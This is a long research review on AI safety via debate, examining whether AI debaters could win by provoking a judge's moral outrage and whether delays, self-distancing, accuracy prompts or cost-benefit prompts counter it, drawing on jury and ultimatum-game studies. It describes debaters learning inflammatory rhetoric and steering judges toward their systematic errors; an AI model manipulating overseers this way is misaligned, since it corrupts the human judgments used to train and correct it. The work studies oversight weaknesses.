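# Delay, self-distancing, accuracy prompts and cost-benefit prompts as checks on outrage-driven judgment

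## What are the four checks, and what would it mean for one to work?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a language model, picks the winner. The judge needs to decide based on the arguments, but anger can interfere with this. Four possible checks on that anger are simple enough to include in a judge's instructions or schedule: a forced delay before the verdict, self-distancing (thinking as an outside observer would), an accuracy prompt (a reminder to ask what is true) and a cost-benefit prompt (an instruction to weigh the consequences of each option).

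Suppose two systems debate before a judge whether the law should let hospitals pay living kidney donors. One argues that with payment more donors would come forward and fewer patients would die waiting, and that a regulator could set the price and screen the donors. The other raises a serious objection, that most of the donors would be poor people who underrate the risk to themselves. It then adds that only someone with contempt for the poor could defend so monstrous a trade. The judge gets angry at the side defending payment and rules against it. The objection about poor donors may be strong enough to justify that ruling, but the ruling alone doesn't show whether the judge relied on the objection or on the anger provoked by the word "monstrous".

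### How a verdict becomes a training signal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* and described its simplest form. Both systems see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system wins and which loses, following a written instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

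The hope is that a judge can recognise a flaw she would never have found herself. In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday, and one system answers Alaska while the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alaska's advocate objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bali's advocate replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't need to know any of this beforehand. The approach depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiment can show whether it holds in a given setting.

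The verdict affects more than a single debate because it is also the training reward. Over many rounds, training strengthens whatever the winner did and weakens whatever the loser did. Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues expected a second model, trained to predict human verdicts, to judge most of the debates. That model would also learn the human judges' habits and apply them to far more debates than the humans ever read.

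A judge's random errors do little harm, because neither debater can learn much from noise. But if an error always runs in the same direction, a debater can learn to produce it. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, distinguishes the questions people ordinarily ask from those that trained debaters raise. A judge may be wrong on at most a small fraction ε of ordinary questions, but debaters choose what to argue about and may steer towards the ones she gets wrong. A judge who errs on 2 ordinary questions in 100 could then err on most of the questions that reach her. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar worry about research written by AI systems, that optimisation pressure concentrates the mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

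Anger is a plausible weak spot of this kind. If calling something "monstrous" wins slightly more often than a measured reply, training will favour it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, observed something similar outside debate. They had a small language model write campaign messages for political candidates, then trained it on the messages preferred by a majority of simulated voters, played by another language model. The trained version beat its untrained self in about 52.4% of head-to-head comparisons, and the share of its messages that an AI grader flagged as populist rose from 26.7% to 30.0%. Both effects are small, and the experiment included no human voters.

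A debater, unlike a campaign message, faces an opponent who can answer back. That should help, though perhaps less than we would like. Irving and colleagues describe a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. The opponent shows that the weaker point was misleading, which under their rules ought to settle the debate, but the judge may still be tempted to believe the convincing one. The rules of actual experiments don't keep rhetoric out either. The instructions to debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) call for "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric" and make winning the primary objective. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that devices such as jargon and padding shifted human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side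 that used them.

### Questions without an answer key

Liu and colleagues could tell which verdicts were wrong because their debates concerned detective stories with known culprits. The dispute over paying for kidneys has no known answer to check verdicts against. Parts of it are factual, such as whether more donors would come forward, but two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a poor person's consent to a risky sale should count as free.

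Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, explain that debate is most useful where no other source of truth exists, because otherwise one could train on that source directly. But without such a source, nobody can measure whether debate reached the right answer. They advise starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not, then working up to value-laden ones. Researchers have mostly stayed close to the first kind. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. Their argument assumes that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough, and it covers only questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) did test debate on subjective moral questions, but acknowledges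 that its design provided no way to evaluate the judge's accuracy.

For value questions, Irving and Askell suggest defining the correct answer as the one a person would give if she had all the relevant knowledge, had been told of her biases, and could think for as long as she liked. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. By that definition, the judge in the kidney debate made a mistake if she would take back her verdict under those conditions. Irving and Askell doubt that the notion is well defined for real people, and they expect disagreements to remain even then. Still, it gives some meaning to the worry that a judge decided a moral question badly.

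### Moral outrage and the outrage-driven verdict

Moral outrage is anger at a perceived violation of a moral standard, together with a wish to blame or punish. *Will Moral Outrage Stand Up* (2010) separates outrage from personal anger, which a person feels at harm to herself. It argues that measurement cannot tell the two apart, so an experimenter has to vary the circumstances, for instance by making the victim of an unfair exclusion either the participant or a stranger. Rothschild and Keefer (2017), in *A Cleansing Fire*, also describe outrage as anger at a third party for breaking a standard of justice or fairness, and link it to a desire to punish. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, people who felt angrier about a violation also reported stronger motives to punish, whatever form the punishment took. Although this is a correlation, it supports including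 the wish to punish in the definition.

The word "perceived" is there because the violation may not be real. In *Violations of Moral Standards versus Emotional Reactions*, Jessop, Kim and Sloman ask whether outrage needs a violated standard at all, or whether other features of a situation can produce it. This matters for a debate judge because an AI debater only has to make something look like a wrong to make the judge angry, whether or not it is one.

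A verdict is outrage-driven if it would have been different had the same facts and reasons been presented without arousing outrage. The strength of a judge's outrage does not show whether it decided the case. A furious judge may give the same verdict she would have given after reading a dry summary, while mild irritation may be enough to tip another judge in a close case. Under this definition, an outrage-driven verdict may or may not be a mistake.

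### The four checks

All four checks draw on psychology's distinction between Type 1 thinking, which is fast and heuristic, and Type 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberative. Irving and Askell expect a person's direct answer to a question to reflect mostly Type 1 thinking, and they would like to train AI systems on a combination of the two. Anger comes with the fast judgment. A check can weaken the anger, prompt more slow thinking, or direct the person's attention elsewhere.

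A **forced delay** is a minimum time that must pass before the judge can give a verdict. After the last speech the screen might read "You can enter your verdict in ten minutes", or ask the judge to come back tomorrow. A delay could work in two ways. Anger may fade, in which case the judge could spend the ten minutes on a walk. Or deliberation may override her first intuition, in which case she has to spend the time thinking about the kidney debate, and a shorter wait might be enough. The two can also conflict, since going over the offending speech may keep her angry. Liu and colleagues kept each speech on the screen for a minimum time, which guarantees time to read but adds no pause for reflection after the last speech. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda leaves open whether more time to reflect helps or hurts, given that slower judges produce less training data. It also notes that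 an ideal judge would decide both very easy and very hard cases quickly, which counts against imposing the same wait on every debate.

In **self-distancing**, the judge thinks about the matter as an outside observer would. A judge named Maria might read: "Before you decide, describe this debate as an onlooker would. Use your own name in place of 'I'. What does Maria make of each side's case, and why?" The assumption is that distance lowers arousal, and that Maria's anger affects her less while she is describing it along with the rest of the debate. The exercise takes a minute or two and needs no waiting period, so judges with hundreds of debates to get through could in principle use it.

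An **accuracy prompt** is a short message or task that draws attention to whether a claim is true. It might be a line above the verdict buttons ("Remember to consider whether each side's claims are accurate") or a small exercise ("How accurate is the claim that most paid donors would be poor?"). It doesn't require the judge to become less angry. It is based on the assumption that she can tell true from false and wants to, but was thinking about wickedness instead of truth. Irving and colleagues' sample instruction already contains a mild reminder of this kind, since it rewards the most useful *true* thing. They also cite evidence that instructions that focus people on knowledge rather than belief can raise scores on science tests. An obvious limit of accuracy prompts is that the judge can't look up whether a claim like "this trade is monstrous" is true.

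A **cost-benefit prompt** tells the judge to list and weigh the consequences of each option before deciding. A prompt about organ sales might read, "List the main effects of allowing payment and of forbidding it. For each, note who is affected, how likely the effect is and how much it matters. Then give your verdict." The idea is that outrage fixes attention on a wrong and its victim, and writing the list brings other consequences to mind, such as the deaths of patients waiting for organs. Besides slowing the judge down or cooling her off, the prompt tells her which reasons to consider. Someone who believes that selling organs is wrong whatever good comes of it will have trouble fitting that belief into a list of effects.

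### A calmer judge and a more discerning one

It is easiest to tell whether a check that makes judges less severe has worked when the correct verdicts are known. Suppose a judge who hears accusations finds against 80% of the guilty parties and 50% of the innocent ones. Her discernment, the rate at which she accepts correct claims minus the rate at which she accepts incorrect ones, is 30 percentage points. We can test two checks on her, each with 100 guilty and 100 innocent parties.

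| | Finds against the guilty | Finds against the innocent | Discernment | Correct verdicts out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 130 |
| First check | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 130 |
| Second check | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 150 |

The first check only calms people. It spares 20 innocent parties but also lets off 20 guilty ones. An experimenter who measured only anger or severity would still report a success. The second check spares the same 20 innocent parties without letting off the guilty ones.

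A count of correct verdicts can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of cases. If the judge sees 40 guilty parties and 160 innocent ones, the first check raises her correct verdicts from 112 to 136. If she sees 160 guilty parties and 40 innocent ones, the same check lowers them from 148 to 124. Her ability to tell the two groups apart is unchanged in both cases.

*Can we trust the judge*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests modelling debate judges with signal detection theory, which makes this separation more exact. The theory assumes that each case gives the judge an impression of guilt, which is stronger on average for the guilty, and that she finds against a party whenever the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions for the guilty and the innocent, in standard deviations. If the impressions are normally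 distributed with equal spread, d′ = z(rate for the guilty) − z(rate for the innocent), where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The unaided judge scores 0.84, and the second check raises her score to 1.37. The first check mainly moves the threshold, and it lowers her score slightly, to 0.78, because equal changes in percentage points are not equal distances along the curve.

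A higher threshold can be worth having. Most legal systems treat a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal, and a designer of judging rules may agree. But that is a choice about which errors to prefer, and the designer could make it openly by telling the judge to demand stronger proof.

Calm is not a reliable sign of better reasoning. Irving and colleagues cite a study they call somewhat counterintuitive, in which strong negative emotion was associated with less belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. Irving and Askell guess that people are better at judging calm, factual debates than inflammatory ones, but add that the reverse could be true.

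When a judge's verdicts train AI systems, lower severity is also not enough to show that a check works, because a debater learns from the extra wins that inflammatory wording brings. Suppose such wording raises the rate of adverse verdicts from 50% to 70%, and a check lowers those rates to 30% and 50%. The judge is now milder overall, but the wording still adds 20 percentage points, so the debater has the same incentive to use it.

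### When nobody knows the answer

That last comparison can be made without knowing the right verdict, so it is useful for questions like kidney payment. Irving and Askell point to a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, some with White-sounding names and others with African American-sounding names. Employers responded at different rates to otherwise identical résumés. Most people would agree that the name should not have mattered, even though nobody knew which applicants deserved a call.

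The same reasoning gives a test of consistency across framings. An experimenter writes two versions of the kidney debate with the same facts and reasons, one with the talk of monsters and one without, and randomly assigns each judge to one of them. If 70% find against payment after the heated version and 50% after the neutral one, then outrage drove the verdicts of at least 20% of the judges who read the heated version. The true share may be larger, since judges whom the language pushed the opposite way would cancel some of the difference. The test can't identify which judges outrage swayed, because no judge can read the debate fresh twice. A check that works should shrink the 20-point gap. It should also shrink the gap between the neutral version and a third version, in which the advocate of payment calls it monstrous to let patients die for want of a legal sale. UK AISI asks for similar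 experiments on whether small changes to the input of an oversight method produce drastically different outputs.

Consistency alone is too easy to achieve, since a check that confused judges into deciding at random would close the gap completely. The second substitute for accuracy guards against this. A separate panel reads neutral versions of many debates, and its majority verdict on each one becomes the benchmark. The experimenter then counts how often judges who read the heated version, with the check in place, reach the same verdict. Judges deciding at random would match the panel only half the time.

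The panel may be wrong. In the discussion under *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a reader asks how anyone could verify a judge's error rate where no true answers exist. The reply is that more resources, such as teams with more expertise taking more time, can sometimes produce more accurate answers to compare against. That would improve the benchmark, but it could still be wrong, since the members of a careful team can all miss the same thing.

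The measured size of the outrage effect also depends on who writes the neutral version, because two careful editors could disagree about which words are rhetoric and which are part of the argument. Deleting "monstrous" seems harmless, but deleting the claim that the buyers hold the poor in contempt is harder to justify, because if the claim is true, it might be a reason against the policy.

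## How far does anger move a verdict, and is that a mistake?

The four checks are worth the effort only if anger changes a fair number of verdicts. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which people, often acting as mock jurors, decide how much blame or punishment someone deserves. Angrier participants tend to punish more, but it is much less clear how often anger changes a decision, and some of its influence may be legitimate.

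### Anger from an unrelated case

Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Rage and reason*, tested whether anger at one person spills over onto others. They showed 106 students a film scene in which a man beats up a helpless teenager. Beforehand, they told 27 of the students that the attacker was later caught and punished, told 29 that he was caught but went free on a technicality, and told the other 50 nothing about his fate. Another 27 students saw no film.

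In what looked like a separate study, all the students then read four accounts of careless or reckless behaviour. In one, a parking attendant leaves a car with a faulty brake at the top of a hill, and it rolls into someone on a scooter. In another, a foreman notices a loose safety guard but keeps the assembly line running, and a worker loses two fingers. The students rated how much blame and how much punishment each person deserved.

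The film made all three groups about equally angry. Their anger averaged 4.18 on a scale from 1 to 8, against 1.56 for students who hadn't seen the film. But anger predicted severity only among students who believed the attacker had escaped punishment. In that group, differences in anger accounted for 51% of the variation in how harshly students treated the parking attendant and the others, compared with 3% among those who believed he had been punished and 1% among those who knew nothing of his fate.

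Students who thought the attacker had been punished were harsher on people whose harm seemed more intentional, even when the analysis accounted for anger. Among students who thought he had escaped punishment, the link between intent and punishment weakened when the analysis accounted for anger, and it was no longer statistically significant. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that an unpunished wrong turns people into "intuitive prosecutors", who want to restore order and are less particular about whom they punish.

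The 51% describes how closely anger and severity went together among 29 students, and a group that small gives an imprecise estimate. It doesn't mean that anger made punishments 51% harsher or changed half the decisions. Goldberg and colleagues don't report that these students were harsher on average than the others. The least angry among them looked somewhat more lenient than equally calm students who thought the attacker had been punished, though that difference could be due to chance. The measure of anger also averaged anger with contempt, disgust, sadness and other feelings.

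Still, the experimenters assigned the news about the attacker at random, so it is reasonable to think that the news changed the link between anger and punishment. If so, people can stay angry without letting their anger affect their next decision, and the four checks could work without making the judge calmer.

The experiment also suggests that anger might be most likely to sway a debate judge when a debater describes a wrong that nobody has put right. She is then in the position of the students who thought the attacker had escaped. She can't punish the wrongdoer, but she can rule against the side that seems to defend him. The experiment didn't test this, since the students judged people unconnected with the film.

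### Shared outrage and erratic awards

Goldberg and colleagues studied anger that came from outside the case. The best-known work on anger at the case itself concerns punitive damages, which a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment, on top of compensating the victim. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) found that people largely agreed on how outrageous a defendant's conduct was and how severely he should be punished, but set very different sums.

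The same three researchers give a less technical account of the study in *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997). They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county and gave each of them ten short cases in which a customer sued a firm over an injury. One group rated how outrageous the firm's behaviour was and a second rated how much punishment it deserved, both from 0 to 6. A third group named a sum in dollars.

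The researchers then drew random groups of 12 answers and treated the middle answer in each group as a jury's verdict. They did this for every version of every case and checked how well the verdicts of one set of simulated juries predicted those of another. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement about how the cases compared, and 0 would mean none. The correlation was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only 0.42 for dollars. In the case with the highest punishment rating, 95% of the simulated juries awarded between $500,000 and $15 million.

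Sunstein and colleagues explain this with their outrage model. A person first feels some degree of outrage at what the defendant did. That outrage, together with the harm to the victim, determines how much she wants to punish. She then turns that wish into a dollar amount, taking the size of the firm into account. The data fit these steps fairly well. Worse injuries raised the punishment ratings slightly but left outrage unchanged. Large firms paid about $1.0 million on average and medium-sized ones about $0.5 million, although outrage and punishment ratings were the same for both.

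Most of the disagreement seems to arise at the last step, when people choose a dollar amount. The dollar scale has no upper end and no agreed reference point, so two people who want equally severe punishment may pick very different numbers. Similarly, when listeners can rate the loudness of a tone with any number they like, one may call it 10 and another 200, even if they hear it the same way.

A debate judge doesn't face that difficulty, because she only has to pick a winner. We can therefore infer little from the erratic awards about how erratic her verdicts would be. But if a designer wants judges to report how strong each side's case was, the awards are a reason to avoid open-ended scales.

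The correlation of 0.86 between outrage and punishment across the simulated juries doesn't show that outrage distorted the verdicts. More outrageous conduct may deserve more punishment, in which case a perfectly fair juror would produce the same pattern. To find outrage-driven verdicts, the researchers would have needed a version of each case with the same facts but less to provoke anger, and they didn't use one.

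### What discussion adds

In *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman tested whether talking a case over cools people down. Each of 3,048 people from Phoenix, Arizona, watched a video of one injury case and privately recorded either a punishment rating from 0 to 8 or a sum in dollars. They then had half an hour to agree on a verdict in juries of six.

Discussion made the juries more extreme. In the five most serious cases, the average punishment rating rose from 5.06 before discussion to 5.36 after it. In the five least serious, it fell from 1.84 to 1.54. These changes are small on a scale of 0 to 8, but the dollar awards changed much more. In *The outrage heuristic*, Sunstein (2024) describes the case of a man who nearly drowned when his defective yacht sank. The median award was $450,000 among individuals and $1 million among juries. In 27% of cases, the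 jury's award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had favoured before discussion.

*Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), the published version of the study, calls the rise in awards a severity shift and attributes it to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one. It is doubtful that the side calling for condemnation has this advantage in every debate, since juries' punishment ratings became more lenient when they discussed mild cases. Sunstein concludes that outraged people become more outraged when they talk, but the experiment measured the wish to punish, not outrage, so their anger may have stayed the same while their judgments became harsher.

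The result suggests that if a panel checking a debate judge's verdicts discusses each case before voting, the discussion may push members towards the side most of them already favoured. They would avoid this by voting independently.

A book by Sunstein and others, which Feigenson reviews in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, draws on some twenty mock-juror and mock-jury experiments and reaches similar conclusions about erratic awards and the effect of discussion. However, much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers. The oil company Exxon paid for the Texas and Phoenix studies, and large firms have an interest in whether juries can set punitive damages sensibly. The researchers disclosed the funding and said that Exxon bore no responsibility for their analysis. A more important limitation for debate is that the participants were ordinary citizens with no training in judging.

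Legal training may not stop feelings from influencing verdicts. Experimenters gave judges hypothetical cases that raised the same legal question but involved either a more or a less sympathetic party. The judges tended to favour the party more when it was sympathetic. This tests outrage-driven verdicts more directly than the jury studies do, because the party's appeal had little or no bearing on the legal question. But the judges mostly felt sympathy or dislike, and people can dislike a party without being outraged by it.

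### Why incidental and integral anger need different tests

The students in the film experiment felt incidental anger, which came from a source unrelated to the cases they judged, while the mock jurors felt integral anger, which was caused by the case itself. Using evidence about one kind as evidence about the other is risky, as the results for a related emotion show.

Incidental disgust appears to have little or no effect on moral judgments, though many psychologists once believed it made them harsher. Experimenters exposed people to a foul smell, a dirty desk or a bitter drink, then asked how wrong various acts were. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) pooled the published and unpublished experiments and found a very small average effect, about a tenth of a standard deviation, which largely disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency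 to publish positive results. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) later had eleven laboratories repeat one of the best-known experiments, in which a bitter drink had seemed to make people more severe. With more than 1,000 participants, they found no sign of the effect.

These failures should lower our confidence in any single small study of how an unrelated feeling affects moral judgment, including Goldberg and colleagues' film experiment. They don't refute that experiment, because they concern disgust rather than anger. Reviews of the field can sound more definite. Emotion Researcher's *Emotion in the Behavior and Decision Making of Jurors and Judges* describes angry mock jurors as more certain, less systematic and more reliant on simple cues, based partly on experiments of the same kind from the same period.

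However, the failures are almost no evidence about integral outrage. A person who knows that her disgust comes from a bitter drink can set it aside, and she has no reason to connect it with the act she is judging. Someone who is angry at an argument for paying kidney donors does connect the two, and her anger feels to her like a response to the argument's merits.

Incidental anger is easier to test than integral anger, which comes from the case itself. An experimenter can make a random half of the participants angry about something irrelevant, for example by showing them a film about a beating before they judge whether a foreman was careless. Any resulting difference in their verdicts is an error, because the film has no bearing on what the foreman did. With integral anger, removing whatever made the judge angry may also remove a fact she ought to consider, so the test has to compare heated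 and neutral versions of the case that contain the same facts.

A debate judge could feel both kinds of anger. If she judges 30 debates in an afternoon, integral anger at the ninth becomes incidental anger in the tenth. An experimenter could test for this by giving every judge the same calm debate, such as one about a tax rule, after either a heated debate or a neutral one, and comparing the verdicts. Going by the film experiment, the effect would be strongest when the heated debate left a wrong unpunished. If anger does carry over, changing the order of the debates might help more than any instruction to the judge.

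The size of the effect remains uncertain for both kinds of anger, and none of this research shows what percentage of verdicts outrage changed. The closest figure from AI debates, Liu and colleagues' result on jargon and padding, doesn't measure outrage either.

### Can anger be right?

The comparison between heated and neutral presentations has so far used the calm verdict as the standard, and some philosophers and legal scholars would object to that. Amia Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, argues that anger can be a fitting response to a real wrong, roughly as admiration can fit a beautiful painting. Whether anger is fitting doesn't depend on whether it does any good, so a person may have excellent practical reasons to stay calm about an injustice and still be right to be angry about it.

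If that is correct, someone who learns of a serious wrong and feels nothing may be missing something. Maroney, in *The Emotionally Intelligent Judge*, similarly questions the usual view that a good judge notices her feelings and puts them aside. She asks whether emotion might sometimes contribute something valuable to a legal decision.

Anger could plausibly improve a verdict. Suppose someone judging a debate on paying kidney donors reads that clinics in an earlier payment scheme hid the surgical risks from donors. She gets angry before she can say exactly why. The anger keeps her attention on the concealment, and on reflection she sees that it undermines the claim that the donors consented. A check that prevented her anger might also have kept her from noticing this.

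The Texas study partly supports the idea that outrage carries information. People of different sexes, incomes and ethnic groups ranked the cases in almost the same order when they rated how much punishment each deserved, and punishment followed outrage closely. Outrage also depended on what the firm had done and not on how badly the victim happened to be hurt, which is what many philosophers would want from a judgment of blame. But agreement isn't proof of accuracy, because a whole community can share a mistaken norm. Sunstein and colleagues also studied only product injuries, and expected more disagreement over matters such as civil rights.

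Sunstein trusts outrage less. In experiments he describes in *The outrage heuristic*, people set the same punitive damages whether a firm's wrongdoing was likely or unlikely to be detected. On an economic view of punishment this is an error, because a firm that usually escapes detection needs a larger penalty to deter it. Sunstein concludes that a justice system built on ordinary outrage will make serious and systematic mistakes from a utilitarian point of view, which judges punishments by their consequences. Someone who thinks punishment should match the wrongness of the act might see no mistake in these results, and the experiments can't settle which view is right.

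### When an opponent can produce the anger

The argument for apt anger is weaker in a debate than in ordinary life. A judge's anger is evidence about the case only if she gets angry more often when there is a real wrong than when there isn't, and an advocate who can make her angry at will removes that difference.

A simple calculation shows how much is lost. Suppose half of the cases a judge sees involve a real wrong, and she gets angry in 80% of those and in 20% of the rest. When she gets angry, the chance that she is looking at a real wrong rises from 50% to 80%. Now suppose a skilled debater can anger her in 80% of cases of either kind. Her anger then tells her nothing, and the chance stays at 50%. If the debater succeeds in only 60% of the cases without a real wrong, her anger raises the chance to about 57%. In general, the odds of a real wrong go up by the ratio

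P(anger | wrong) / P(anger | no wrong),

which falls to 1 as the debater gets better at provoking her.

Lawyers already try to stir jurors' emotions in their opening and closing statements or with disturbing evidence. The Jury Expert, a publication on trial practice, describes these attempts and warns that the results may not be the ones lawyers intended. An AI debater could be trained on many thousands of verdicts, while a lawyer has to rely on instinct and experience.

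The reply doesn't refute Srinivasan's main claim, because anger at a real wrong is still fitting even if a manipulator could have produced the same feeling without one. A debater's power to provoke anger is also probably always limited. Real wrongs may remain easier to get angry about than invented ones, and an opponent can point out that an accusation is baseless. An experiment would have to measure how much of the anger such a rebuttal removes.

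Apt anger can also mislead a judge who applies it to the wrong question. Suppose one debater lies about the other side's evidence and gets caught. The judge's anger about the lie is apt, and the lie is a reason to distrust that debater's other claims, but it doesn't show that the policy he defends is bad.

### What a check should remove

A good check should therefore remove the influence of anger that would have arisen without any relevant wrong, and leave the influence of the wrong itself. An experimenter can separate the two by varying the facts as well as the wording. In half of the kidney debates, both sides accept that clinics hid the risks from donors, and in the other half that clinics disclosed them. Each version comes in neutral and heated wording. The table gives invented figures for the share of judges who find against payment.

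| | Clinics disclosed the risks | Clinics hid the risks |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 40% | 60% |
| Heated wording, no check | 55% | 75% |
| Heated wording, successful check | 40% | 60% |
| Heated wording, numbing check | 50% | 50% |

Heated wording adds 15 points whether or not the clinics hid the risks. The successful check removes those 15 points but keeps the 20-point difference that concealment makes. The numbing check makes judges less severe in the worst cases, but it also makes them treat clinics that hid the risks the same as clinics that disclosed them.

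The design can also test an argument in favor of anger, that heated wording only helps judges give the concealment its proper weight. If so, the neutral verdicts are the mistaken ones, and heated wording should move verdicts mainly when something was concealed. In the invented figures, it moves them just as much when nothing was concealed, which counts against the argument.

Neither comparison requires the judges to be calm. A judge may still be furious with the clinics after a check has worked, just as the students who thought the attacker had been punished were still angry when they weighed the foreman's intentions.

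## Does waiting make people punish less?

A forced delay only requires the person judging to wait. Economists have studied delays using a bargaining game in which people can give up money to punish someone for treating them unfairly. In several of these experiments, people punished less after a wait, but in others they punished just as much or more. The effect seems to depend a lot on what people think about while they wait.

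### Turning down free money

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum such as €10 with a second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, both get the proposed amounts. If she rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The players are usually anonymous and play only once, so a responder who cared only about money would accept even €1. In practice, most people reject offers that low.

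A responder who turns down €1 gives up that money to deprive the proposer of €9, so researchers often treat the rejection as a punishment. There is some evidence that anger motivates these rejections. Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, cite brain-imaging experiments in which rejections correlated with activity in the anterior insula, a region often associated with anger and disgust. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, found that responders who received a fifth of the money felt angrier than those who received half. One responder attributed a rejection to "my desire to pay player A back".

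But a calm person might also prefer nothing to an unequal split, and some economists attribute rejections to a stable preference for fairness. A delay can help distinguish this explanation from anger, because anger should fade over time and a stable preference should not.

### Ten minutes and a questionnaire

Grimm and Mengel ran the game with 168 students in Maastricht, half of them proposers and half responders. Every responder saw her offer right away. In one condition she accepted or rejected it immediately and then filled in a questionnaire. In the other she filled in the questionnaire first, which delayed her decision by about ten minutes. In the questionnaire, some students answered neutral questions, such as their favourite colour, some solved problems like those in intelligence tests, and some gave their opinions on social justice.

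Nobody who decided immediately accepted an offer of €1, but 66% of those who waited did. For offers of €2, acceptance rose from 16% to 75%. The delay made no clear difference to acceptance of higher offers. In the published article, Grimm and Mengel (2011) say that acceptance of low offers rose from under 20% to between 60% and 80%. The choice of questionnaire didn't seem to matter, though each group was too small to rule out a difference.

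These effects are very large, but they come from few people. Espinosa and Kovářík (2015), in *Prosocial behavior and gender*, reanalysed a larger set of data from the study, with 84 immediate decisions and 132 delayed ones. Across all offers, acceptance was 73.8% without a delay and 89.4% with one, so only 22 of the immediate decisions were rejections. Since immediate responders rejected more than 80% of low offers, at most 27 of them can have received one.

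Espinosa and Kovářík also report that the delay affected men but not women. This is weak evidence because the comparison included only 45 women and the difference between the sexes was borderline (p = 0.054). In a third condition, 126 responders decided at once and could then revise their decision after the questionnaire. They too rejected fewer offers the second time. When Espinosa and Kovářík compared them with people who decided only once, the sexes didn't clearly differ.

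The delay also changed which offer earned a proposer the most. When responders decided immediately, an offer of €1 earned the proposer nothing, and the most profitable offer was an equal split. After the delay, an offer of €1 earned about €5.94 on average (a 66% chance of keeping €9), more than the €5 from an equal split. A proposer who learned from experience would therefore offer less to calm responders. Similarly, if a debater learns from verdicts and usually loses when misrepresenting the evidence angers the judge, a pause that removes the judge's anger may also remove the debater's reason to be honest.

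### A day's wait and a lottery ticket

Oechssler and colleagues (2015) tested a much longer wait. They recruited 1,250 people online and let proposers choose between a 5:5 split and an 8:2 split. Responders accepted or rejected the offer, and only then learned that they could change their minds. An email 24 hours later took them back to the decision.

Some participants played for cash and others for lottery tickets, each worth €1 on average and offering a chance to win €500. The lottery was a cheap way to imitate high stakes, because people often prefer a small chance of a large prize to its average value in cash. The table shows how participants responded to the 8:2 offers.

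| | Lottery tickets | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Responders who received an 8:2 offer | 112 | 94 |
| Rejected it at first | 31 (27.7%) | 40 (42.6%) |
| Rejected it after 24 hours | 23 (20.5%) | 37 (39.4%) |
| Changed from rejecting to accepting | 11 | 9 |
| Changed from accepting to rejecting | 3 | 6 |

Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when the stakes seem high, but the counts support this only weakly. Eleven people relented in one group and nine in the other, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The fall in the lottery group was statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.029), which ignores the possibility that waiting makes people harsher. A two-sided test gives about 0.057, just above the usual threshold.

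Of the eleven people who relented in the lottery group, nine gave a reason like "two lottery tickets are better than none". Yet when they made their final decision, responders to the 8:2 offer reported about as much anger in the lottery group as in the cash group. The day's wait seems to have given people time to put self-interest first, whether or not their anger had faded. A debate judge gains nothing by ruling for the side that angered her, so ultimatum game experiments may overstate how much a wait would change her verdict.

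This experiment may understate the effect of waiting, because responders had already given an answer before the wait began, and Oechssler and colleagues point out that people may be reluctant to contradict themselves. If so, a judge should wait before committing to a verdict. But being asked to reconsider may itself prompt people to change their answers, which would make the experiment overstate the effect.

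Two further experiments suggest that resentment fades faster than goodwill. In *The effects of time delay in reciprocity games*, Neo, Yu and colleagues (2013) also found fewer rejections in the ultimatum game after a delay, but delay had no effect in the investment game, in which the second player decides how much to return to someone who has entrusted her with money. In *Reciprocity under Brief and Long-Time Delays*, Gagnon and Noussair (2020) told workers their wage and later let them choose how hard to work. Effort depended less on the wage when workers chose after several weeks rather than within a few hours, and the change seemed to come from workers on low wages.

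However, the link between feelings and punishment may not be simple. In a follow-up to the ultimatum game, Neo and colleagues found that people felt more satisfied and less disappointed after waiting, as one would expect if they were cooling off. But those whose satisfaction had increased were more likely to reject the offer.

### Distraction, brooding and reappraisal

In *Retribution and emotional regulation*, Wang, Sivanathan and colleagues (2011) looked more closely at what happens during a wait. They ran five experiments on how direct victims and third parties punish people who fail to cooperate.

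In Experiment 1, people punished less after a delay. Experiments 2A and 2B tested why. Negative emotions fell during the delay, and this fall accounted for the milder punishments.

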